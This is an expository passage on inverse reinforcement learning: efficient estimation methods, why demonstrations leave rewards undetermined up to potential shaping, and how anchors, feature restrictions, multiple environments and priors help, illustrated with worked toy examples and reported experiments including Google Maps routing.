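Under softmax with $\beta = 1$, $V(s) = Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ for any action. Turning back at the second gate is worth 0 and happens 20% of the time, so being at that gate is worth $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. At the first gate he is equally likely to carry on or turn back, so the two must be worth the same:

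$$r_1 + 0.9 \times 1.61 = 0, \qquad r_1 \approx -1.45$$

The stretch from the second gate to the hilltop has a reward of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. He therefore dislikes the first stretch and walks it to reach the second. The learner computed these rewards without solving a planning problem for any candidate reward.

In general, the learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy from the frequency of each choice. If the reward is linear, the action values under that policy are

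$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot \hat F(s,a) + \hat E(s,a)$$

where $\hat F(s,a)$ is the discounted feature total to expect from taking $a$ and then following the estimated policy, and $\hat E(s,a)$ is the discounted entropy of the later choices. Neither depends on $\theta$. With $K$ features, the learner solves $K+1$ sets of linear equations once, and fitting $\theta$ is then an ordinary logistic regression, which has no false peaks.

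Sanghvi and colleagues timed both methods. On a 64-by-64 grid, the nested method took 10,699 seconds and Hotz and Miller's took 104. On a simulated car with 10,000 states, they took 4,196 and 194 seconds.

The drawback is sensitivity to noise in the estimated frequencies. If the walker reaches the second gate only five times, there is about a one in three chance that he never turns back there. The estimated probability of turning back is then zero, which makes the gate's estimated value infinite. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002) reduce this problem by repeatedly using the fitted rewards to compute a better estimate of the policy and then fitting the rewards again. If the estimates converge, which usually takes fewer than ten rounds, they match those of the nested method. In Sanghvi and colleagues' test on the 64-by-64 grid, the repeated procedure took 341 seconds.

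The nested method can work better when data are scarce. Sanghvi and colleagues tested the methods on a grid with three features, for path, obstacle and goal. A few demonstrations were enough to show that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, but not how often it takes each action in each square. The nested method needs only the feature totals, and it did well with few demonstrations, where the faster methods did badly. In the simulated car task, each state had its own feature, which removed this advantage, and all the methods did poorly until they had about 400 demonstrations.

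### Alternating single steps

Zeng and colleagues keep both loops but don't run the inner one to completion. Each iteration improves the policy once for the current reward, samples one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy, and uses the difference between the two to adjust the reward parameters. The policy is always slightly out of date, so the slope is slightly wrong. The error stays small because a policy improves quickly under a fixed reward and each iteration changes the reward only a little.

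They prove that after $K$ iterations the average squared slope of the log likelihood is of the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$. Cutting it to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many iterations. The proof has three main conditions:

- Under every policy, the process must forget its starting state at a geometric rate. The three-state icy drive breaks this condition, because being home and being stuck both last for ever.
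- The reward must change smoothly with its parameters, and its slope must have a fixed limit.
- The step size for the reward must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The proof also assumes that the current policy's soft values are known exactly at each iteration. The practical version, tested with neural-network rewards on simulated robots, only estimates them.

A small slope means the program has nearly stopped climbing, but with a non-linear reward it may have stopped at a false peak. With a linear reward, concavity rules out false peaks, so the result becomes a guarantee about the true maximum. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* describes the same approach for economic models and makes the same distinction between linear and non-linear rewards.

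### Learning from a fixed record

To sample trajectories from its own policy, the learner has to act in the environment or have a simulator. Letting it act in the environment isn't acceptable if the task is, for example, treating patients. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data and runs the alternating method inside the estimated model. It subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, so that the simulated policy stays close to situations that the data covers.

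The method actually maximises an approximation to the log likelihood. Zeng and colleagues show that the approximation is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big|p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\big|\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated model, $C$ is a constant that reflects the size of the values, and the average is over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The learner therefore needs good data only where the demonstrator goes. Errors there matter more for a patient demonstrator, as the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

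However, both likelihoods in this comparison assume that the demonstrator plans inside the estimated model, including its penalty, and the bound doesn't cover the error from that assumption. Suppose a driver always takes the main road, and the learner has no data on the lane. The penalty makes the lane unattractive in the model, so the learner can explain the driver's choice without inferring that the driver dislikes the lane. The larger the penalty, the less of the choice the learner needs to attribute to the reward. In effect, the method assumes that the driver avoids whatever the learner doesn't know about, even though a driver who has lived there for 20 years may know the lane well.

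### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* removes the search over reward functions. The user still has to supply a condition that picks out one reward function. Here, the condition is that the average reward in each state, weighted by a chosen policy $\mu$, equals a known number $g(s)$. The method then has three steps.

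1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $u(s,a) = \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Solve the following equation for $Q$:
$$Q(s,a) = u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$
3. Set $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

This $Q$ is an aid to calculation and differs from the demonstrator's action values. Its equation contains no maximum or log-sum, so it is linear, and the learner can solve it by repeated regression. Each round computes the right-hand side using the recorded next state and the previous round's $Q$, then fits a regression to predict it from the recorded state and action. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or list the states.

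For the walker with two gates, let $\mu$ be the policy of always turning back, with $g = 0$. At the second gate, $Q$ is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for turning back and $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for carrying on. The difference gives the second stretch a reward of 1.39. At the first gate, $Q$ is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for turning back and $-0.69 + 0.9 \times (-1.61) \approx -2.14$ for carrying on, so the first stretch has a reward of −1.45. Both rewards match Hotz and Miller's.

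The regressions can use data on every action, whereas an earlier method, DeepPQR, learns values only from the times the demonstrator took one reference action. In simulations with 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error was above 4 and the new method's was below 0.5. Rare actions are still a problem, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. In the paper's error bound, the classifier's contribution grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any action. This factor is 10 if the demonstrator takes its least likely action 1% of the time.

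### A fast answer to the wrong question

Faster methods can also return the wrong reward if the demonstrator model is wrong. Suppose the walker with two gates never thinks ahead. He carries on from the first gate half the time because he is indifferent to the first stretch, so its true reward is 0. With enough data, the nested method, Hotz and Miller's method and the regressions would all return −1.45, because they assume that he plans with $\gamma = 0.9$.

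The fit does not reveal this error, because the wrong rewards reproduce the walker's choices exactly. But suppose the farmer closes the path to the hilltop, so that the walker can only turn back at the second gate. The estimated rewards then predict that he will carry on from the first gate 19% of the time, when he will actually do so half the time, as before.

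## What demonstrations leave undetermined

The walker who never thinks ahead violates the noise model, so the learner gets his rewards wrong. A learner can also get the rewards wrong when the noise model is exactly right and it has unlimited data. Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax model with soft values and $\beta = 1$. The learner knows the discount factor and watches long enough to learn the exact probability of every action in every state and of every transition.

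With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the learner has $|S||A|$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the demonstrator's policy supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. For 100 states and 5 actions, that makes 500 unknowns and 400 known numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this count and prove that the missing numbers are the values of the states. Whatever value one picks for each state, exactly one reward function gives the demonstrator those values and the observed policy. (If the demonstrator's discount factor or biases are unknown too, the same choices have to determine even more.)

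### Potential shaping

Attach any number $h(s)$ to each state, and change the reward function to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This change is called potential shaping. Two reward functions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), and Cao and colleagues proved it in IRL terms.

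To see that shaping leaves the policy alone, let $Q$ and $V$ be the soft values under $r$, and try $Q - h$ and $V - h$ as the soft values under $r'$. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is then

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

The log-sum-exp of these action values is $V(s) - h(s)$, so both soft Bellman equations hold, and for $\gamma$ below 1 they have only one solution. The policy depends on $Q - V$, and $h$ cancels in that difference, so the policy is unchanged.

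For the other direction, use the earlier relation between a reward function and its log-policy reward:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If $r'$ has soft values $V'$ and the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other cancels the logarithm and leaves potential shaping with $h = V - V'$.

Suppose a traveller moves between two places, A and B, and at each step can stay or go to the other. All the true rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the traveller picks each action half the time. Let $h(A) = 0$ and $h(B) = 4$.

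| Place | Action | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | go | B | 0 | 2 |
| B | stay | B | 0 | −2 |
| B | go | A | 0 | −4 |

The shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour as the original ones, even though they seem to describe a traveller who enjoys the trip to B and hates being there. Shaping adds 2 for setting off to B and subtracts 4 one step later. Discounted to the time of setting off, the 4 is worth 2, so the two changes cancel.

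If the road closes and "go" at A just returns the traveller to A, both actions lead to the same place. The shaped reward for "go" is still 2 higher, and no later deduction offsets it. The predicted probability of choosing "go" is therefore $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$, while the true probability is still 0.5. Different values of $h(B)$ can give any prediction between 0 and 1, so the demonstrations put no limit on the error.

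Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment if the extra reward depends on where the traveller actually ends up. Under that rule, a traveller who returned to A would receive no loan. But in IRL the learner estimates one reward for each action in each state, so the estimate still reflects the old destination when the environment changes. The learner cannot tell from the record whether the 2 is for setting off or for arriving.

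### A known reward in every state

Demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, so an obvious remedy is to assume the reward of one action in each state. Economists call this action the anchor action. Kang explains that in Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its cost is assumed rather than estimated.

If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, the softmax formula gives

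$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s')$$

The values are the only unknowns on the right, so each state gives one linear equation. For $\gamma$ below 1, the equations have a single solution, and the remaining rewards follow from the values and the policy. In the example, if we assume that staying has a reward of 0 at both A and B, their values are equal and going also has a reward of 0.

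Kang calls this assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. Every softmax policy has a reward function that satisfies the assumption, so it rules out no behaviour, and no amount of data from one environment can disprove it. If it is false, however, it can still lead to wrong predictions.

In the walk with two gates, the anchor was a reward of 0 for turning back at either gate. Suppose the true reward for turning back at the second gate is −1, because the way home is longer. Being at the second gate is then worth 0.61, not 1.61, and the first stretch has a reward of −0.55, not −1.45. If the farmer ended the path after the first stretch and a bus took everyone home from there, the learner would expect the walker to set off 19% of the time, but he would do so 37% of the time.

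How much a false anchor matters depends on where the anchor action leads. Let $e(s)$ be the true reward of the anchor minus the assumed one. The estimated rewards are then the true ones with potential shaping, where

$$h(s) = e(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_s)\,h(s')$$

So $h(s)$ is the total discounted error from starting in $s$ and taking the anchor action forever. If the anchor action keeps the agent in the same state, an error of 0.1 there becomes an $h$ of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the anchor action ends the process, the error doesn't build up. If the process never ends and the error is the same in every state, all the rewards shift by the same amount, which doesn't change which policies are optimal.

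This makes quitting an attractive anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who estimated the rewards of people reading serialised fiction and used them to compare pricing policies, such as which episodes to put behind a paywall. Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get nothing further once they stop reading. That is plausible for someone who loses interest halfway through, but less so for someone who stops at a cliffhanger and minds not knowing what happens.

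### Restricting what the reward depends on

A learner can instead assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Any preference between two actions must then come from where they lead:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b]\big)$$

At A, staying leads to A and going leads to B. The traveller does each half the time, so A and B must have equal values and therefore equal rewards. The shaped rewards are no longer candidates, because they depend on the action.

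Demonstrations can contradict this assumption, but not an anchor. There are $|S|(|A|-1)$ equations and only $|S|$ values, so many policies have no solution. For example, if travel between A and B is tiring in both directions, the choices at each place imply that the other is worse, and no reward that depends only on place can explain both.

Other violations can't be detected from the demonstrations. Suppose B is at the top of a hill, and the traveller dislikes the climb (−1), enjoys the descent (+1) and doesn't care where he is. With $\gamma = 0.5$, he climbs 38% of the time he is at A. A second traveller who gets 0 at A and −1 at B, and is indifferent to climbing and descending, would behave identically. But if a cable car replaced the climb, the first traveller would go up 57% of the time so that he could walk down, while the second would still go up 38% of the time.

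Even if the reward depends only on the state, whether demonstrations can identify it depends on how the environment connects the states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if different actions in the same state can lead to them, or if a chain of such links joins them. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked.

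This condition fails for a commuter whose mornings always lead to evenings and evenings to mornings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 9 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting 10 from every evening state changes none of the commuter's choices. The learner therefore can't infer how much the commuter likes mornings compared with evenings, which would matter if a new job involved only one of them. The condition also fails for the icy junction, because no road leads back to it.

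*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead allows the reward to depend on the action, but assumes that it stays the same over time and that the demonstrator faces a fixed deadline. Choices change as the deadline approaches, which separates immediate rewards from later ones. At the last step only the immediate reward counts, so under the shaped rewards the traveller at A would choose "go" 88% of the time, not 50%. A result of Cao and colleagues implies that two steps starting from A are enough to identify all the rewards in this example up to a constant.

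The learner must also be given the reward that the demonstrator receives at the end. A traveller who is indifferent to the trip but has a bed waiting at B, worth 4, would choose "go" at the last step 88% of the time. Without this information about the bed, the learner would infer that he enjoys the trip.

### Adversarial learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, tries to learn the reward and the shaping separately. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's moves from those of the learner's current policy, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier gives each move a score of the form

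$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The idea is that $h$ will absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in $g$. When the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, the score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the information that behaviour cloning already provides. So the separation has to come from other assumptions. Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the following conditions hold:

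- The reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Every state can follow some other state or itself, and all the states are linked.
- Training reaches an exact equilibrium.

If $g$ can depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits again. When outcomes are uncertain, the score depends on which next state occurs, but $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ doesn't, so the two may never match exactly.

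The method can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A policy trained with an earlier adversarial method failed completely because that method's reward depended on how the ant moved before the change. With the new method's reward, the ant learned to crawl differently.

### Watching in more than one environment

The shaping term depends on the transition probabilities, so changing them can reveal it. If the learner observes the traveller choosing "go" half the time at A after the road closes, it can rule out the shaped rewards.

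More generally, suppose the learner observes the same reward function at work in two environments, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two must agree in every state and action:

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')]$$

This gives $|S||A|$ linear equations for $2|S|$ unknown values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S|-1$, meaning that $2|S|-1$ of the equations are independent. This condition can hold for demonstrations from two people with different discount factors in a single environment, or from one person who adapts when the environment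 changes.

In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. The test also succeeded on a 100-square grid, both when the two demonstrators faced different amounts of random movement and when only their discount factors differed.

Small errors in the transition probabilities can make a matrix pass when the true matrix would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore add a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing one more independent equation. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and transition matrices accurate to within 0.01, a second-smallest singular value above about 0.025 guarantees that the true matrix passes.

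The main risk is that the demonstrators have different reward functions. Suppose the indifferent traveller uses the open road, and a keen walker chooses "go" 88% of the time on the closed one. A learner that treats them as the same person will fit the shaped rewards in the table to their choices at A. It will mistake their difference in taste for a dislike of B that neither has, and only their choices at B could reveal the error.

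Wrong discount factors can cause similar problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In most of its test problems, only the true combination allowed one reward function to explain all the demonstrators. But in a toy problem with two demonstrators, every combination did, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

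A learner cannot identify some rewards, however many people it watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes on its own. A driver who loves sunshine makes the same choices as one who doesn't, because no choice affects the amount of sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable like this.

### Choosing the environments

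An experimenter who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for useful variation. Amin and Singh studied this for perfectly optimal demonstrators whose rewards depend only on the state. If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, a small number of experiments recovers any non-constant reward function up to its scale and a constant. No experiment can go further with such demonstrators. (With softmax choices and a known $\beta$, the scale is identifiable as well.)

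Usually only certain environments are available and demonstrations are expensive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure for this case:

1. Request demonstrations in each available environment in turn until the reward estimate is fairly reliable.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the demonstrator's policy would respond to changes in the reward that the data have not yet pinned down.
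3. Request the next demonstration where that response is largest, update the estimate, and repeat from step 2.

They prove that after the first phase, the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This rate holds for the worst of the available environments and doesn't depend on how many there are. An environment outside the set may add a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

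In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. When it skipped the first phase and chose actively from the start, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The full procedure needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with this version, so the first phase may be unnecessary in practice, even though the proof requires it.

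The active learner often picked mazes with no reachable goal. In these mazes the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. A person who couldn't reach any goal might look for a way out or give up, and a learner that assumed softmax behaviour would draw the wrong conclusion about their preferences from either response.

Villin and colleagues also compared methods on sets of ten environments that differed from one another by varying amounts. After 100 demonstrations, the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for active choice without the first phase, 0.20 for cycling through the ten, and 0.24 for IRL in a single environment. Behaviour cloning in a single environment had a loss of 0.20, so copying the demonstrator transferred better than inferring a reward from one environment.

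These results come from simulated demonstrators with a known noise level. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error.

### Predictions that survive

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues found important classes of such predictions in 2021, though other predictions, including some about welfare, depend on the assumptions used to narrow the possible reward functions.

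The proof about shaping shows that shaping cancels as long as each available action leads where it did before, so the learner can predict what happens when someone removes an option. For example, the earlier prediction was that the walker carries on from the first gate 19% of the time when the hilltop path is closed. This is correct even if turning back from the second gate really has a reward of −1, as long as he does plan ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$.

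The shaped reward also still predicts correctly when a known charge is added. If the traveller has to pay a toll worth 1 to go from A to B, both the true and the shaped rewards predict that he will go 31% of the time. To make this prediction, the learner needs to know how much a pound is worth in units of reward. The two rewards may predict differently if the icy lane is gritted, because gritting changes where an action leads.

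Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for predicting behaviour when the transitions change. A learner that has watched demonstrators in two environments can predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. This can hold even when the reward is far from identified. They tested the condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent. No number of demonstrators could identify the reward, but four, each facing a different mix of winds, were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other mix.

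In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity rises and falls on its own. Data from two firms facing different amounts of variation did not identify the reward, because the resulting matrix had rank 552 and identification required 799. The learner could still predict investment exactly in a third setting, where the shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it fully identifiable.

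A similar result applies to people who share a reward function but discount future rewards differently. If every state has an action that keeps the person in that state, then observing two people with different discount factors in one environment is enough to predict how a third, with any other discount factor, would behave there.

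## Restricting the form of the reward

In the investment example, data from two firms did not determine the reward until Rolland and colleagues limited it to a weighted sum of three known features. The same data were then sufficient. Potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged, but the shaped versions of a reward function usually fall outside such a narrow class, so the restriction excludes them.

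### Weighted sums of known features

The most common reward class contains the weighted sums of features that the researcher chose in advance, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The traveller, for example, moves between A and B with $\gamma = 0.5$ and is equally likely to stay or go in both places. If every action in each place has its own free reward, there are four unknowns, but his choices supply only two numbers. If the learner instead assumes that he cares only about being at B and making a trip, there are two unknowns, the weights $w_B$ and $w_T$.

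| Place | Action | Reward | Change under potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | $-0.5\,h(A)$ |
| A | go | $w_T$ | $0.5\,h(B) - h(A)$ |
| B | stay | $w_B$ | $-0.5\,h(B)$ |
| B | go | $w_B + w_T$ | $0.5\,h(A) - h(B)$ |

Staying at A has a reward of 0 in every candidate, so $h(A)$ must be 0. The reward for leaving B must equal the sum of the rewards for leaving A and staying at B. Shaping changes that sum by $0.5\,h(B) - 0.5\,h(B) = 0$, so $h(B)$ must be 0 too. No two candidates produce the same behaviour, and the only one that fits the traveller's choices has both weights equal to zero. The learner then correctly predicts that closing the road makes no difference.

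A linear class also needs less data. Vroman's 16-by-16 grid has 256 squares but only 16 weights, one for each region, so the learner can use visited squares to estimate the reward of unvisited ones in the same region. With soft values, the gradient of the log likelihood is still the observed feature totals minus the expected ones.

The drawback is that the learner can't represent a preference for anything the features leave out. It attributes the preference to whichever included features are correlated with the missing one. Suppose the muddy path has a reward of −2 for the mud and 0.61 for the blackberries that grow beside it. The walker still takes the dry path 80% of the time, and a learner whose only feature is mud gives it a weight of −1.39. If the farmer lays boards over the mud, this learner predicts that the walker will use each path half the time, but he will take the one with blackberries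 65% of the time. The original journeys don't reveal the error, because the model fits them perfectly. Journeys that included a second muddy path, without blackberries, would have revealed it, because no single weight on mud could fit the walker's choices about both muddy paths.

### A goal that no weighted sum can express

A linear reward can fail even when the features cover everything that matters. Vroman built a ten-state problem to show this. A square has a reward of 1 if it is both red and striped, and 0 otherwise. From the start, going right or up leads to squares that are alternately red and striped, and going left leads to plain squares. Going down leads through two plain squares to the goal, which the demonstrator then reaches every third step.

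Let $x$ be the weight on red and $y$ the weight on striped, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Ignoring a 10% chance that a move sends the demonstrator back to the start, the four options are worth

$$\text{right: } \frac{\gamma x + \gamma^2 y}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{up: } \frac{\gamma y + \gamma^2 x}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{left: } 0, \qquad \text{down: } \frac{\gamma^3 (x+y)}{1-\gamma^3} \approx 2.69\,(x+y)$$

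Down is better than left only if $x + y$ is positive. But right and up are worth $4.5\,(x+y)$ on average, so whenever $x + y$ is positive, at least one of them is better than down. No weights therefore make down, the demonstrator's choice, the best action.

Vroman's linear maximum likelihood algorithm always picked a wrong direction from the start, and it scored worse than an agent that moved at random. To allow other reward classes, Vroman wrote a modular version that repeats three steps:

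1. Calculate how the log likelihood would change if the reward of each state changed slightly.
2. Move each state's reward a little in the direction that raises the likelihood.
3. Use any standard regression method to predict the new rewards from the features, and replace the rewards with its predictions.

The regression method determines which reward functions can be learned. With linear regression, the modular version gave both features a weight of zero and did no better than chance. With a regression tree, which splits the squares by one feature and then by another, it learned to act optimally from a small number of demonstrations. The tree gave the highest reward to squares that were both red and striped, but it also gave plain squares a fairly high reward because the demonstrator crosses two of them on the way to the goal. The learned reward therefore differed from the demonstrator's,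 although it produced the right behaviour here.

A linear class could also have solved this problem with a third feature, equal to 1 on squares that are both red and striped. But someone has to know which combinations to include. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

Vroman's "XOR" problem is harder. An agent can push a block around a 4-by-3 grid with three rooms, and the features record which room the agent is in and which room the block is in. The demonstrator earns a reward when the agent is in the red room or the block is in the blue room, but not both. The modular method learned to act optimally with either a neural network or a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards. An earlier IRL method, also based on a Gaussian process, had solved the "AND" problem but did no better than chance on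 this one. The outcome evidently depends on the details of the model, or of how the learner fits it, as well as on the broad type of reward class.

### The cost of a richer class

A richer class of reward functions can express more goals, but it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Vroman saw no sign of such overfitting when training and testing in the same environment, and so designed a test with new environments. Each environment was a 3-by-3 grid with three features. One feature marked the goal, the only thing the demonstrator cared about, and the other two were distractions that applied to about half the squares at random. The learner saw one demonstration in each training grid and then acted in ten new grids.

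A learner that could only give every square the same reward never found the goal. A linear learner performed optimally after 5 training grids. Learners that used products of two or three features eventually did as well, but Vroman reports that they needed at least 25 grids (although the training sizes listed for the experiment stop at 20). Because each feature is either 0 or 1, the linear class has 3 independent weights, compared with 6 for products of two features and 7 for products of three. Even a few unnecessary weights meant that the learner needed many more grids when each grid supplied only one short demonstration.

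Penalising complexity in the regression, a common way to prevent overfitting, stopped the algorithm from making progress when there were few states. The regression treated the small changes from step 2 as noise and returned the same reward function as before.

### Priors as soft restrictions

A prior makes some reward functions less plausible without ruling them out. The Laplace prior, for example, favours rewards close to zero:

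$$p(r) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{s,a} |r(s,a)|\Big)$$

Its logarithm is the same penalty that Ng and Russell's margin rule subtracts. The rest of the margin rule resembles the log likelihood of a very noisy demonstrator. Suppose there are two actions, the record contains each state once, and $g$ is the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the other one. Under the Boltzmann model,

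$$\log \pi(a^* \mid s) = -\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta g}\right) \approx -\log 2 + \frac{\beta g}{2} \quad \text{when } \beta g \text{ is small}$$

Maximising the posterior then means maximising the sum of the gaps minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, which is what the margin rule does. (With more actions, the likelihood compares the demonstrated action with the average of the others, while the margin rule compares it with the closest rival.)

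The two diverge when the gaps are large. With $\beta = 1$, widening a gap from 0 to 1 raises the log likelihood by 0.38, but widening it from 5 to 6 raises it by only 0.004. The margin rule gives both changes equal weight, so it widens the gaps until the rewards reach their limit. Although its inventors designed it for perfect demonstrators, it therefore comes closest to a Bayesian estimate when demonstrators choose almost at random.

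With the walker's ten journeys and $\lambda = 1$, the Laplace prior shrinks the most probable difference between the two rewards from 1.39 to 0.85. If $\lambda$ is 3 or more, the difference is exactly zero. With 1,000 journeys in the same proportions and $\lambda = 1$, it is 1.38, so the prior has almost no effect. But the Laplace prior doesn't determine the level of the rewards. Giving 0.85 to the dry path and 0 to the muddy one has the same penalty as giving 0 to the dry path and −0.85 to the muddy one. A prior breaks a tie only if it makes one of the tied candidates more probable than the rest, as the penalty on squared rewards did earlier.

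In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use "prior" more loosely, to mean a rule that picks the simplest reward function among those that reproduce the demonstrator's policy. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. Their 5-by-5 grid with 5 actions and 50 time steps has 6,250 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 5,000 independent numbers.

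Shehab and colleagues' first rule picks the reward function that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending the current period for as long as a single fixed reward function can explain the behaviour, and then begins a new period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. In tests with five true changes, the algorithm found all of them when it had the exact policy or 8 million demonstrations. With 200,000 demonstrations, it found 1.1 on average, because the estimates were uncertain enough to fit an explanation with fewer changes. The rule therefore tends to miss real changes when data are scarce. It would also poorly describe rewards that change gradually, such as those of someone getting thirstier.

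The second rule assumes that the rewards at every time step are weighted sums of the same few features, but doesn't specify those features. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one time step, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. They tested the method on a demonstrator whose interest in two squares, home and water, drifted over time. They then used the learned rewards in a grid with added walls and in one with "sticky" squares that are hard to leave. The scores below are log likelihoods of the behaviour that is optimal in each new grid, so higher is better.

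| Source of the policy | Walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Lowest-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The lowest-rank reward transferred almost perfectly. With added walls, both other IRL methods did worse than keeping the old policy. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method had the demonstrator's exact policy and its assumption about the features was true. The earlier method could handle far less data.

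### A reward with 360 million parameters

A reward class doesn't have to be small to be useful. The Google Maps reward function, for example, has 360 million parameters by Rawat and Rust's count. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network with about 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn. The features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type.

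Google's team compared several reward classes in a smaller set of cities by how often the model's best route exactly matched the driver's. A hand-designed reward, based on travel time and some penalties, matched 42.7% of driving trips. A learned linear reward matched 45.5%, and a neural network 46.3%. A "sparse linear" reward, which has a great many weights but only a few that matter for any one route, matched 49.3%. Combining it with the neural network raised the figure to 50.3%. Worldwide, the combined reward matched 49.6% of driving trips and the hand-designed one 42.8%, which is the 16% improvement the team reports.

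These classes ranked differently by likelihood. The average negative log likelihood was 3.9 for the linear reward and 26.7 for the sparse linear one, so the sparse reward gave the drivers' actual routes much less probability. It probably gave far too much probability to its best route when that route was wrong. The combined reward had the best likelihood, at 2.9, as well as the most matches.

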